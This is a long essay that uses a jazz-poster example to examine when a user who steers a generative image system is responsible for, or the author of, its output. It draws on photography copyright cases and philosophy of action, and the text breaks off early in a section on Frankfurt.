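# When a person who steers an AI system is responsible for what it produces

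## What does it mean to steer an AI system, and what does responsibility mean here?

Generative AI systems produce pictures, text, music and video in response to instructions. The user gives the instructions and accepts or rejects the results, and the provider is the company that builds or runs the system. A user can influence an output a great deal without drawing a line or writing a sentence of it, and courts, copyright offices and philosophers disagree about what follows from that influence. Some of the disputes are about ownership and whether the user counts as the author of the result. Others are about harm and whether the user has to answer for a picture that copies someone's work or insults a real person, even if the user asked for neither.

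Suppose a user is organising a jazz evening in a harbour town and needs a poster. They type a prompt (a written description of the picture they want) into an image generator, asking for a heron playing a double bass on a pier at dusk, as a two-colour woodcut. In the first picture the heron is standing next to the bass. The user tries again, first with the same prompt and then with a few words changed, and rejects seven pictures in all. The eighth is right except that the heron has three legs. The user marks the extra leg, tells the system to replace it with water, adds the date and place in a layout program, and publishes the poster on the town's website. A week later an illustrator writes to say that the heron looks very much like one in a print of hers, which the user has never seen.

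### From prompt to picture

An image model is a large program that has learned statistical patterns from millions of existing pictures. Many image models are diffusion models, and Arielli, in *On Vector Agency*, describes how these work: the model begins with random noise, something like the static on an old television, and refines it repeatedly into a plausible picture under the guidance of the prompt. The noise comes from a number, the seed, which the system normally picks at random for each request. The process has roughly this form:

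picture = G(prompt, settings, seed)

G is the trained model, which the provider supplies. The user writes the prompt and may change some settings. Usually nobody chooses the seed, and a new seed gives a new picture, so the user in the poster case could enter the same prompt twice and get two different herons. Text generators also vary, because they draw each word at random, with likelier words drawn more often.

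Some systems let the user fix the seed. On the image generator Midjourney, a user who repeats a prompt with the seed 123 gets nearly identical images, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025). Fixing the seed makes an image repeatable, but the user still can't foresee what the image will look like without running the prompt.

Prompts also leave most of a picture open. The poster prompt doesn't specify the angle of the bird's neck or the width of the pier, so the model fills these in. The model can also miss details the prompt does include, as it did with the bass in the first picture. Some providers also rewrite the prompt. The Copyright Office noted that ChatGPT turned people's requests into longer, more detailed prompts for the image model DALL·E 3, so the model worked partly from words the user had not written. *Exploring Instant Photography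 using Generative AI* (2026), a study of an instant camera built on this technology, names four places where a result can drift from what the person wanted: the intention, the wording, the system's interpretation of the wording, and the image it makes from that interpretation. If the organiser wanted a melancholy heron but never wrote "melancholy", the problem began with the wording, before the system did anything.

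### Ways of steering

Steering covers everything a user does to influence an output. Arielli sorts it into five levels, from writing a one-word prompt to retraining the model. Courts and copyright offices have had to make somewhat finer distinctions, so the order below makes their decisions easier to follow.

Steering starts with writing a prompt. A user who enters a prompt like "sunset" starts a process but hardly directs it. Each added detail about subject, setting or style narrows what the model is likely to return, though never to a single picture.

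Redrawing means asking for a new output that does not build on the previous one. It is still redrawing if the user rewords the prompt, because the model starts over from new noise and uses nothing from the rejected picture. The user can still apply what they have learned about wording, and researchers have measured how much control that adds.

Selecting means choosing among the results. It determines which picture the public sees, though it doesn't change the picture itself. But the user can only pick from what the system offers. Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that counting a user's actions doesn't settle authorship, because a person can enter many prompts, regenerate repeatedly and make the final choice while still working mostly within possibilities the system set.

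Revising changes part of an existing output and keeps the rest. In Midjourney's tutorial, the user outlines a region of a lithograph of a meadow trail, asks for a meadow stream, and gets new versions of that region only. The poster's third leg was removed the same way. Revising can look just like prompting because the instruction is again a few words, but it starts from the earlier picture, so one decision can build on another. People who edit images with AI seem to care about this. In *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026), a user study, one participant preferred not to keep prompting for corrections because "here I can just adjust the sliders or the numbers myself". Participants generally described the results as partly theirs and partly the machine's, and they saw their authorship in directing the AI and deciding what stayed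 in the image.

A user can also supply a sketch or reference image. Add-ons such as ControlNet make the model follow an outline or a pose, so the organiser could have drawn the heron's silhouette and let the model add the woodcut texture. If the user made the sketch, they contribute some of the image's form as well as its description. Someone who uploads another artist's heron gains control over the output but hasn't contributed its shape.

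Editing by hand doesn't involve the model. The user chose the typeface for the date and place on the poster and decided where to put them.

Expert users can do more, such as adjust how strictly the picture follows the prompt or retrain the model on their own work. Arielli thinks that at this point the user becomes a co-creator of the model itself.

The order runs roughly from less to more influence over the picture's form. It does not rank responsibility, since a single careless or malicious prompt can make someone blameworthy.

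### Five senses of "responsible"

In *Responsibility*, Tognazzini (2013) calls responsibility "remarkably easy to use but dreadfully difficult to understand". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated part of the difficulty with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer analyses in Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for his passengers' safety because that was his job. He was responsible for the loss of the ship because his drinking caused it. He always maintained that the winter storms were responsible, though storms can be responsible only in this causal sense. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, despite rumours that he was insane. Courts held him responsible for negligence and for the loss of life and property, and he was morally responsible for the deaths.

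For AI outputs, five senses matter most, and they overlap with Hart's only in part.

The weakest sense of responsibility is having caused the output. Without the organiser there would be no poster, so the organiser is a cause of it, along with the provider and everyone whose pictures went into the training data. But causing something shows little about whether someone is to blame for it. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, Duff (2009) imagines walking down a hall when a running child knocks him into a valuable vase. His stumble helps to break it, but he isn't to blame.

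The author of a work is the person its creative content comes from. Authorship in this sense is a legal status as well as an everyday description. Philosophers also call the person who did an action its "author", and the two uses are easy to confuse. The organiser is clearly the author of the act of publishing, but may not be the author of the heron.

Credit and blame are moral judgements about what a person deserves for an outcome, and they need not be symmetrical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that it can be reasonable to blame someone for a minor wrong, while minimally decent behaviour often seems too little to praise.

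A person is answerable for what happened when others can properly ask them to explain and defend it. In Duff's example, he has driven into your car. You can demand an explanation before you know whether he did anything wrong, and you can criticise him if he walks off with a shrug. His answer may clear him, for instance if he swerved to miss a boy, or if the steering failed even though he had maintained the car properly, but in giving it he accepts that he had something to answer for. If an unforeseeable fit had left him unconscious at the wheel, he could instead deny that he had acted at all. In Duff's view, moral answerability usually covers even accidents that were nobody's fault.

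Liability, finally, is a legal duty to bear the consequences of a harm or infringement, though Duff also uses the word for moral blame. The law can impose this duty without fault. One of Duff's examples is an English offence of letting polluting matter into controlled water, which a person could commit without any way of knowing about the pollution. He thinks such convictions are unjust. A person can also deserve blame without being criminally liable. Someone who breaks a vase through mere carelessness is to blame, but criminal damage requires at least recklessness.

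The illustrator's letter shows how these senses of responsibility differ. The organiser chose the picture and published it, so they helped to cause the resemblance and have to answer for it. Ignoring the letter would be a separate fault. "I had never seen your print" is a real answer, and it may well remove the blame. Whether it removes liability depends on the law, which may apply regardless of what the organiser knew. They can take some credit for the idea of a bass-playing heron and for the judgement to pass over seven worse pictures, but hardly for the cutting of the lines. If they had recognised the print and published the picture anyway, they would be blameworthy, but they would have no stronger claim to be the heron's author.

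Feeling in control of an AI system does not by itself make a person responsible for what it produces. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026) tested a system that asks users about its assumptions before it generates anything. Participants generally reported a sense of agency and control, but they disagreed about ownership and authorship. The study was exploratory, and the paper presents this result as a source of hypotheses.

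Cao separates the senses less cleanly, treating authorship as a position of answerability in which an author can defend the work, respond to challenges, and revise or retract it. That may be right about authors, but the poster example suggests that someone can be answerable without being an author, because the organiser must answer for the heron whether or not they count as its author.

### What copyright asks

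Copyright gives an author exclusive rights over a work, above all the right to copy it. In the United States the author has to be human. A federal court applied that rule to AI in 2023, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, where the applicant had described an image as made autonomously by a computer algorithm and claimed no part in generating it. The work must also be original, meaning that it comes from its author and shows some creative choice. The US threshold for originality is very low, but the Supreme Court held in *Feist* (1991) that effort, or "sweat of the brow", doesn't count towards it. Other countries word the test differently.

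The third basic rule separates idea from expression. Anyone may make a picture of a heron playing the bass. Copyright can protect only the particular form the picture takes, so a user who claims a generated image has to show that some of its form, and not just its subject, came from them. American courts faced this problem long before AI, in disputes over commissioned work. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, a nonprofit had conceived a sculpture and hired an artist to make it. The artist's sketches and execution made him an author, and, as the Copyright Office reads the litigation, the nonprofit's detailed suggestions and directions were not enough to make it a joint author. In a French dispute that Arielli describes, Daniel Druet claimed authorship of wax figures he had sculpted for the artist Maurizio Cattelan, who had the concept. Druet lost, although the figures had required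 countless artistic decisions from him. In both disputes, if one person's claim failed, another person could still be the author. When a user's claim to a generated picture fails, there is no other person who made it, and the picture may have no author.

Copyright can also cover only part of a work. The organiser might hold copyright in the poster's arrangement of words and image, if it is creative enough, but not in the image of the heron itself. Copyright may also protect a sufficiently creative prompt as a piece of writing, but that doesn't determine who owns the picture.

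Copyright decisions are some of the best evidence on how much steering is enough. A court has to decide whether a person sufficiently controlled a particular picture, whereas a philosopher can answer "partly", and the court often has a record of the prompts, settings and corrections. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court accepted a user as author after more than 150 prompts and later adjustments, but the US Copyright Office holds that revising and resubmitting prompts, however often, is not a sufficient basis for claiming copyright.

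These decisions allocate a property right, though, and they leave out things that matter morally. Hard work doesn't make a work original, but people reasonably give some credit for it. Legislatures can also name an author for convenience. A British statute treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for a computer-generated work that has no human author as its author. The largest omission is the idea behind a work. Someone who types "the mayor as a rat" and publishes the first result has supplied only an idea, which copyright doesn't protect, but the mayor will object to that idea.

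## How did photographers come to count as authors of what a camera produces?

Courts faced the question of whether a person who operates a camera is the author of its pictures more than a century before image generators existed. The camera's promoters had made it hard to say what the photographer did, because they credited the picture to nature. Farley recounts in *The Lingering Effects of Copyright's Response to the Invention of Photography* (2004) that Louis Daguerre advertised his process in 1838 as one that let nature reproduce herself, and that early publicity promised that users needed no knowledge of drawing.

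### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Napoleon Sarony, one of the best-known portraitists in the United States, took publicity photographs of Oscar Wilde, who was touring the country. Sarony kept props in his New York studio and used a mechanical device to hold sitters in unusual poses during exposures that could last up to a minute. His "Oscar Wilde, No. 18" shows Wilde in a velvet suit, knee breeches and silk stockings, apparently deep in thought. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied it without permission and put 85,000 prints on sale. Sarony sued and won $610, and the company took the case to the Supreme Court.

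The US Constitution allows Congress to protect the "writings" of "authors". The company argued that a photograph is not a writing and has no author. It said an engraver or a painter puts their own conception into a picture, while a photographer only operates equipment that transfers the outlines of an existing object to a plate. In the company's view, somebody might deserve a patent for the chemicals or the apparatus, but the person using them added nothing original.

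In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884), Justice Samuel Miller decided whether photographs counted as "writings" by looking at what Congress had already protected. The first copyright statute, in 1790, covered maps and charts, and Congress added prints in 1802. Photographs were not listed because they did not exist yet. For "author", Miller used a dictionary definition, the person "to whom anything owes its origin". Relying on the trial court's findings, he concluded that Sarony was the author of his photograph of Oscar Wilde because he had given visible form to his own mental conception by posing Wilde, choosing and arranging the clothes, draperies and props, composing the outlines, controlling the light and shade, and drawing out the expression he wanted.

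Everything on the list happened before the exposure. Farley thinks the Court was straining to find authorship away from the machine. Photographers of the time also retouched and coloured their pictures, and in 1857 Oscar Rejlander had exhibited a composition pieced together from more than thirty negatives. Such handwork resembles painting more than arranging a curtain does, yet Miller did not mention it. Farley points out that this omission conveniently let other courts keep treating the camera as a neutral recorder and accepting photographs as evidence. A simpler explanation is that Miller took the list from Sarony's own brief, where it also appears.

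Nobody examined that list closely. A studio of this size almost certainly needed more than one worker, and assistants may have done much of the staging. But as Farley notes, no one in the lawsuit proposed anyone else as the author, so the Court had no reason to ask who had moved the draperies.

The division of labour did matter in *Nottage v. Jackson* (1883), an English case that Miller quoted. The owners of a London firm had arranged to photograph the Australian cricket team and sent an employee to do it. The judges held that the employee was the author, and one of them described the author as the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who had put the sitters in position. The owners were much like someone who writes a prompt, since they chose the subject and left the picture's appearance to somebody else.

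Miller wrote that the company's description of photography as purely mechanical might be true of "the ordinary production of a photograph", but on that question "we decide nothing". He added that a photographer whose copyright is disputed should have to prove the work's originality, because nobody had examined it at registration.

### The later tests

American judges gradually stopped asking for that proof. In 1903, in a case about a circus advertisement, Justice Holmes wrote that a person's reaction to nature always contains something unique. In 1921, Judge Learned Hand thought that even the simplest photograph shows its maker's influence. *Reconciling Copyright Originality for Photography and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Kaiser, Song and Frankel, 2025) describes two later decisions. In one, an appeals court found enough creativity in a dentist's "before and after" pictures because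 the dentist had taken them close up, told the patient to look at the camera, and shown her smiling. In the other, a court protected a New Yorker's phone picture of an arrest he happened to walk past, crediting his decision to take it when he did. Adian (2022) would go back to Miller's reservation and deny copyright to ordinary photographs, arguing that idea and expression can merge in a photograph.

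Kaplan (2005), in *Mannion v. Coors Brewing Company*, tried to say more exactly what a photographer contributes. Kaplan, a federal judge in New York, had before him a beer billboard that closely resembled Jonathan Mannion's portrait of the basketball player Kevin Garnett. Mannion had photographed Garnett from below against a cloudy sky, in white clothes and a great deal of jewellery. The billboard showed a different man, with a similar pose, angle, sky and light. Kaplan distinguished three ways in which a photograph can be original:

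- **Rendition** is how the picture shows its subject, through angle, light, exposure, filters and developing.
- **Timing** is catching the right moment, as when a wildlife photographer caught a salmon apparently leaping into a bear's mouth.
- **Creation of the subject** is arranging the scene itself, as a photographer did who sat a couple on a bench with eight puppies on their laps.

The distinction affects how much the copyright protects. Anyone else may photograph another bear at the same waterfall, because the photographer's rights cover the image and not the animals. But the photographer of the puppies could stop a sculptor from recreating the arranged scene. In Mannion's case, a reasonable jury could have found for either side, so Kaplan refused to decide infringement without a trial.

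The advertisers had argued that Garnett, not Mannion, had chosen the clothes, jewellery and pose. Kaplan replied that Mannion had orchestrated the scene, even without planning every detail, and had then decided to capture it. Mannion had told Garnett to dress plainly, wear as much jewellery as possible and look "chilled out". This is about as close as the photography cases come to prompting, because Mannion gave a broad instruction, Garnett filled in the details, and Mannion received credit for the arrangement. However, Mannion could see how Garnett had followed the instruction before he took the picture.

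Kaplan also complained that earlier courts had confused a photographer's decisions with the originality of the result. Choosing a lens may help make a picture original, but only through its effect on the picture. Gorsuch (2008), then a federal appeals judge, applied a similar principle to computer models in *Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* Meshwerks had measured Toyota's vehicles and built digital wire-frame versions for use in advertising. The work took 80 to 100 hours per vehicle, and by the company's account its staff had placed about 90 per cent of the data points by hand. Gorsuch found no originality because the shapes came from Toyota's designers, and other firms would later add the colours, backgrounds and lighting. He wrote that judges look at "the final product, not the process", so skilled and even creative labour does not guarantee protection. He treated Meshwerks's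 aim of making an exact copy as further evidence against originality, but added that people who make art accidentally or spontaneously can still hold copyright. The copyright scholar William Patry (2008) found the opinion persuasive but still had doubts about the result.

Gorsuch subtracted whatever originated with someone else and looked at what was left. The same method would remove whatever the model supplied in a generated picture, however many hours the user had spent on it.

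European law reached a similar conclusion in a different way. In *Painer* (2011), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered Eva-Maria Painer's portraits of a young girl, Natascha Kampusch. Newspapers printed them years later, after Kampusch had escaped from a kidnapper. The court held that a portrait photograph is original if the photographer made free and creative choices that give it a personal touch. *Intent, control and creative freedom in AI-Supported Output* (Berbec, 2025) lists the choices the judges identified. Before the shot, the photographer can choose the background, the pose and the lighting. While taking it, they can choose the framing, the angle and the atmosphere. Afterwards, when selecting the snapshot, they can choose a developing technique or use software.

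Work done after the exposure, which Miller did not discuss, therefore counts toward authorship in Europe. In 2013, a Paris appeals court relied partly on digital clean-up when it protected an auction house's photographs of furniture. The judges in *Painer* also refused to give portraits weaker protection than other works merely because a realistic portrait might seem to leave the photographer little freedom.

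### Hard cases

Control over an output is not enough to make someone its author. The Bridgeman Art Library sold colour transparencies of old paintings, which took expertise in lighting, lenses and film to make. In 1999 Judge Kaplan denied them copyright because they were "slavish copies". The photographers controlled the result almost completely, but they made every choice to reproduce the painting exactly and keep their own contribution out of the picture.

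The film of President Kennedy's assassination has almost the opposite character. Abraham Zapruder, a Dallas dress manufacturer, had gone out with a home-movie camera to film the motorcade. When a publisher brought out a book with sketches copied from his frames, a federal judge had to decide in *Time Inc. v. Bernard Geis Associates* (1968) whether the film was original. The judge held that it was. Zapruder had chosen a movie camera, colour film, a telephoto lens and, after trying several places, the spot to stand on. (The publisher still won, because the judge considered the book's use of the frames fair.)

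Kaplan's later complaint applies to part of this list, since choosing colour film is a weak basis for authorship. The position and angle are better grounds because they are visible in every frame. The film is important because of an event that Zapruder neither intended nor foresaw. He was the author of the record, but copyright in it gave him no rights over the event, and nobody would hold him responsible for the event itself.

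In 2011 a crested macaque in Indonesia pressed the shutter on British photographer David Slater's camera and took a grinning self-portrait. An animal-rights group sued Slater on the monkey's behalf. A federal appeals court held in *Naruto v. Slater* (2018) that the Copyright Act does not allow animals to sue, so it did not have to decide whether Slater was the author.

Slater said he had put the camera on a tripod, fitted a wide-angle lens and set the focus, hoping a monkey would come close. If so, he has a respectable claim to authorship. Andres Guadamuz, a legal scholar whom Berbec quotes, thinks that what a photographer does before the shutter closes matters more than pressing the button. Slater could point to the lens, the camera's position and perhaps his selection of that frame from the others, on the reasoning in *Painer*. If a monkey had run off with an unattended camera, he could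 point only to the selection.

Automatic cameras can take pictures without a person or even an animal pressing the button. Farley observes that the reasoning in *Sarony* gives little guidance on surveillance and satellite pictures, where nobody poses the subject or waits for a moment. Someone chooses where to mount a security camera, but usually for a practical reason such as covering a door. In one American case that Kaiser and colleagues discuss, a woman had left her phone recording inside her purse while a man harassed her. She claimed to have made quick creative judgements about what the phone would pick up, and the court said that this "barely" sufficed at an early stage of the lawsuit. Berbec notes that Germany, Italy and Norway give simple photographs a separate and shorter form of protection, so a photographer there can have rights over a picture without being the author of an original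 work.

Kaiser and colleagues propose a stricter test for all photographs, under which a person's choice must have foreseeably led to an expressive feature of the picture. Someone who crouches by a river for days to photograph a jumping fish passes, because the waiting makes the picture likely, but someone who happens to press the button at a lucky moment fails. They imagine Sarony resting in the armchair after the session while Wilde wanders over to the camera and, without reflection, takes a picture. Under present American law Wilde would almost certainly own the copyright, although Sarony had arranged the light, the room and the camera. Kaiser and colleagues think this is wrong. Wilde might pass their test, however, if he had noticed Sarony slumped in the chair and wanted a picture of exactly that.

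### Does the camera leave room for intention?

The company that copied Wilde's portrait lost its case, but the philosopher Roger Scruton made a similar argument in *Photography and Representation* (1981). He compared an ideal painting with an ideal photograph, both deliberately simplified to isolate what is distinctive about each medium.

Scruton argued that a painting has an intentional relation to its subject, while a photograph has a causal one. A painter can paint a man who never existed, or show a real man differently from how he looked, because what the painting is of and how it shows him depend on what the painter meant. A photograph of a man requires that he existed and looked roughly as he appears in it. The photographer normally has intentions too, but the picture would show the same man in the same way if the shutter had gone off by accident. Scruton concluded that a photograph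 is not a representation in the way a painting is, because it does not express a thought about its subject. He also held that someone who finds an ideal photograph beautiful, meaning one related to its subject only causally, is finding the subject beautiful.

Scruton also had an answer to staged pictures. If a photographer drapes a model and calls the result Venus, the model represents Venus and the camera records the model. The same could be said of Sarony, whose art would then lie in the costume and the pose, which the photograph records. Scruton thought that a photographer who heavily retouches an image has begun to paint.

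Later philosophers attacked different steps of the argument. William King (1992) argued that people often look at photographs out of interest in how they show something, and not only in the thing itself. One can admire how Mannion's low angle makes Garnett tower without caring much what Garnett looks like. Dominic McIver Lopes (2003) accepted for the sake of argument that we see objects through photographs, but denied that this makes the photograph dispensable. Seeing a thing in a photograph differs from seeing it face to face, for instance because the picture can freeze a movement too quick for the eye. Dawn Phillips (2009), in *Photography and Causation*, disputed the idea that a photograph results from a single causal process. Exposure registers light, but somebody has to develop, print or process the result before there is a picture to look at, and decisions at those stages are part of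 photography.

Scruton is right that the scene, not the photographer's wishes, fixes most of the detail in a photograph. But the photographer can still contribute to how the picture looks, and copyright requires much less than Scruton did. Kaplan's category of rendition requires only that some visible features come from the photographer's choices.

A generated picture fits neither side of Scruton's contrast between painting and photography. Like a painting, it can show a heron on a pier where no heron ever stood. But a painter's intention normally guides each part of the bird as it takes shape, while a prompt may not specify the angle of its neck. The model supplies the details that the prompt leaves open, whereas in a photograph the details the photographer leaves open come from the scene in front of the camera.

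### The camera and the image generator compared

People who want copyright in generated pictures often compare making them to photography. Jason Allen, who is suing over the Copyright Office's refusal to register his Midjourney image, has called the camera "another revolutionary creative tool". Berbec develops the comparison in more detail for European law, likening prompting to the photographer's preparation, generating a draft to taking the picture, and selecting and editing to the work afterwards. The comparison fits some of these choices better than others.

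| Photographer's choice | Nearest counterpart for the user | Where the likeness weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Subject and setting | Naming them in the prompt | The photographer finds or builds a particular scene; the user describes a kind of scene |
| Pose, clothes and props | Describing them, or supplying a sketch | The photographer can check them before the exposure; the model may ignore an instruction |
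| Light, angle and framing | Words such as "dusk" or "from below" | The photographer fixes one exact angle; the words fit many |
| Lens and exposure | Choice of model and settings | Lenses have regular effects that a photographer can learn; a model's response is harder to predict |
| Moment | No close counterpart | No event unfolds in front of the user |
| Choosing among shots | Choosing among outputs | The shots record scenes the photographer saw; the model composed the outputs |
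| Cropping and retouching | Editing by hand, or revising a region | By hand, hardly at all; with a prompt, the model fills in the new part |

Suppose the organiser of the jazz evening had instead photographed a stuffed heron and a double bass on the pier at dusk. The idea would be the same as in the prompt, but the organiser could lean the bird against the instrument and it would stay there. If a lamp post seemed to grow out of the heron's head in the viewfinder, they could step to the left. The camera would record the arrangement in front of it by optical rules that the organiser roughly knows. They would not have planned every detail, and a gull might fly into the frame, but they would have seen nearly everything in the picture before pressing the shutter.

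The user whose first heron stood next to the bass could correct the wording, but had no scene to inspect before the model made the next picture. Redrawing also loses the parts that were right, whereas a photographer who takes a second shot from the left still has the same bird and pier. Hugenholtz (2024), in *Copyright and the Expression Engine*, thinks the creative distance between prompts and result gradually disappears as the user responds to drafts, selects and edits. That seems most plausible when each round keeps something from the one before. Removing the third leg from the poster is close to retouching a negative, while asking for an eighth heron is more like sending the London firm's employee out again with a better letter of instructions.

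Berbec responds to the worry about prediction by arguing that artists often cannot predict their results. She borrows the philosopher Jerrold Levinson's distinction between a categorial intention, to make a certain sort of thing, such as a painting, and a semantic intention, to convey something, such as joy. Jackson Pollock could not foresee every splash, but he meant to make a painting and did. A street photographer who catches an unexpected passer-by still gets the picture of street life they set out to take. An AI user who wants a joyful digital painting may get gloomy colours, which miss the semantic intention, but still gets a digital painting. Berbec concludes that an unpredictable output still matches the author's basic conception, because categorial intentions practically never fail. What the output conveys depends partly on the audience and is irrelevant to originality.

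Berbec's argument shows that surprise alone doesn't rule out authorship, which the Zapruder film also suggests. But if it is meant to support the user's claim, it would equally support the claim of somebody who types "sunset", since that person also intends a digital picture and gets one. Berbec herself agrees that a single prompt, or very few, is not enough for a complex image. The intention that matters most to copyright falls between her two kinds and concerns how the picture should look, such as the angle of the neck or the amount of water under the pier. Pollock's splashes were partly unplanned, but they followed the movements of his own arm, and he could watch the paint land and adjust his next throw.

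She argues that European law has no separate requirement of control. Judges look for free and creative choices, and can infer some control if they find enough of them. She admits that using choices to measure control makes the reasoning somewhat circular. This measure also leaves out how a choice reaches the picture. Someone who picks "dramatic light" from a menu and someone who moves a lamp until the shadow falls across Wilde's cheek both make choices, but only the person with the lamp decides where the shadow falls.

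Courts protect photographs whose makers decided very little, which is a harder problem for anyone who would deny authorship to the user of an AI system. Kaiser and colleagues compare the phone picture of the arrest with an AI image that its user had refined over hundreds of prompts, and which the Copyright Office refused to protect. They would remove the mismatch by applying a stricter standard to photographs. They also consider giving both images a thin copyright that would forbid only exact copying, but they worry that even weak rights can stifle other people's work.

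Counting choices misses a difference in how well each person could foresee the picture. The man with the phone controlled almost nothing in the street, but he could see the arrest before he took the picture and knew roughly what he would get. The user who wrote hundreds of prompts may have planned far more and still had to wait to see what each one would produce. Both can look at the result before publishing it, which raises the separate question of whether approving an accident makes it one's own. Judged by foresight at the moment of making, the man has the better claim to authorship, and the user is closer to the woman with the phone in her purse.

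## What makes an outcome a person's own doing?

The judges in the photography cases had to decide whether a picture came from the person who claimed it. Philosophers of action study a more general version of this problem. Butterfill's *Lecture 14* introduces it through Donald Davidson, who asked what distinguishes a person's actions, and Harry Frankfurt, who wanted to explain the difference between what people do and what merely happens to them. Their examples involve coffee cups, torpedoes and cars, but the theories apply to anything a person brings about. They imply different answers about how much of the heron poster was the organiser's doing.

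### One act under many descriptions

Davidson's essay "Agency" (1971) begins with a morning when he shaves, goes downstairs, stumbles on a rug and spills his coffee. Shaving is something he does, while stumbling happens to him. Spilling the coffee could be either. If he empties the cup on purpose, knowing it holds coffee, he spills the coffee intentionally. If he thinks it holds tea, he does not spill the coffee intentionally, but the spilling is still his action because he meant to empty the cup. If somebody jogs his arm, the spilling is not his action.

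Davidson concluded that a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. Hamlet meant to kill the man behind the curtain. That man was Polonius, so killing Polonius was something Hamlet did, even though he did not mean to kill Polonius.

We can describe an action by results that occur far from the person's body. If someone flicks a switch, which turns on a light, which alerts a prowler, we can say that this person alerted the prowler, even if they didn't know anyone was there. The philosopher Joel Feinberg called this way of extending an action to include its results the accordion effect. Davidson insisted that only the description expands. When a queen kills the king by pouring poison into his ear, she has nothing left to do once her hand has moved, and "she killed the king" describes that same movement by its result. He wrote that "we never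 do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature," though he later added that this sentence is misleading on its own.

One of his examples resembles using an image generator. A naval officer presses a button to call a steward for tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*. The officer still sank the ship, though he would not have been the agent if a wave had thrown him against the button. In the same way, an organiser who presses "generate" hoping for a picture of a heron, and gets something very like a stranger's print, has produced the likeness, but would not have done so if a cat had stepped on the key.

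Davidson's test may well be right about agency, but it can't identify authors, because it connects a person to an output without measuring how much of the output is theirs. Someone who types "sunset" and someone who spends a week on one picture have both produced a picture by doing something intentional. An engineer at the provider who started the model's training has too, through a longer chain of causes.

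Davidson's point about descriptions is more useful when applied to one feature of a picture at a time. The organiser intentionally produced a picture of a heron playing a double bass. They also produced a picture of a heron whose neck bends in a certain way, but not intentionally under that description. Someone who only writes prompts will mostly act intentionally under descriptions of subject and style, while copyright mostly protects the particular form. This difference didn't matter to Davidson, because one description under which an act is intentional was enough for what he wanted to explain.

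### Knowing without looking

Davidson took the idea that one act can have many descriptions partly from Elizabeth Anscombe. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, described a man who, by moving his arm up and down, works a pump, fills a house's cistern and poisons the people living there. Asking him "Why?" about each description shows which of these things he does intentionally. If he knows about the poison but truthfully replies that he was only doing his job, then on Anscombe's account he does not poison them intentionally, although few people would excuse him.

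Anscombe also held that people know what they are intentionally doing without having to observe it. A person who answers "I didn't know I was ringing it" was not ringing the bell intentionally. She raised a difficulty for this view. There seem to be two things to know, what I mean to be doing and what is actually taking place, and I can find out the second only by observation. Users of image generators face this difficulty with every request. The organiser knows without looking that they are asking for a heron, but they have to see the image, like everyone else, to know what the heron looks like.

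Part of her answer concerns what gets corrected when intention and result differ. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list and the basket don't match, the shopper changes what is in the basket and the detective changes the list, as Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention*, an encyclopedia entry on the book. When the first heron stood beside the bass instead of playing it, the organiser treated the picture as wrong and tried again, as the shopper would. A user who asks for dusk, gets moonlight, and decides that moonlight was the idea all along has changed the list, as the detective would. There's nothing wrong with that, and painters do it too, but the moonlight is then a poor example of a result guided by the user's intention.

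Anscombe also imagined a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or receiving reports. She thought he could know what was being done, because his knowledge shapes the building rather than merely recording it. But he "must settle everything in a right order", whereas someone who only speculates about a building can leave points open. A prompt leaves many points open. By the director's standard, if the model follows the instruction, the organiser has this kind of knowledge of the bird and the instrument, but not of the angle of the neck. Anscombe thought the director would need a superhuman imagination, and added that real directors check that the builders have carried out one order before giving the next.

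A user can make something intentionally with an AI system even if they have to look at the output to know how it turned out. Potters and darkroom printers also have to look, and they clearly make at least some details of their work intentionally. A potter watches the wall of a bowl rise and feels how thick it is. A darkroom printer sees the image only when it comes up in the developer, and may then decide to give the sky less light in the next print.

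Schwenkler, in *Understanding "Practical Knowledge"*, argues that Anscombe went too far in separating practical knowledge from perception. He gives the man at the pump an unreliable pipe and a meter that shows how much poison has reached the cistern. The man knows that he is poisoning the supply only by reading the meter. His knowledge is still practical, in Schwenkler's view, because it concerns something within his power and he uses it to guide what he is doing. Schwenkler draws on Thomas Aquinas's comparison between God, who creates material and form together, and human makers, who shape existing material and so have to check how it responds.

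If Schwenkler is right, whether an outcome is the user's own doing depends on what they can do after looking at it. The potter sees the wall lean and presses that same wall back. The printer is closer to the user's situation, because every print starts on a fresh sheet. However, the negative stays the same and the printer knows roughly what three more seconds of exposure will do. By this standard, the organiser was working much like the potter when removing the third leg, but not when redrawing.

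Michael Thompson's answer to Davidson is another reply to the worry about looking. Davidson had objected to Anscombe that a man who presses hard to make ten carbon copies may be making them intentionally even though he doesn't know whether all ten are coming out. Thompson answered, in a passage that Schwenkler quotes, that an ordinary person in this position checks the sheets and, if the writing has not gone through, starts again from the last good one. That person is making ten copies all along and knows it. Similarly, a patient user could truly say, during seven failed pictures, "I am making a poster of a heron," and would know it without looking. But this is knowledge of the project, and someone who had hired an illustrator could equally have it.

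In the last section, a photographer got credit for foreseeing the picture, but foresight alone is not quite enough. Schwenkler shows this with Wittgenstein's image of leaves that think "now I'll go this way" as the wind blows them about. Even if the leaves always guess correctly, they have no power over where they go. The man who photographed the arrest did have such power, because he could have pointed his phone somewhere else. A user who repeats a prompt with the same seed can predict the picture almost exactly, but they are only predicting it unless they can also change it in a direction they choose.

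### The coasting driver

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it as it happens. He disagreed with Davidson and others, who tried to tell actions from other events by what had caused them.

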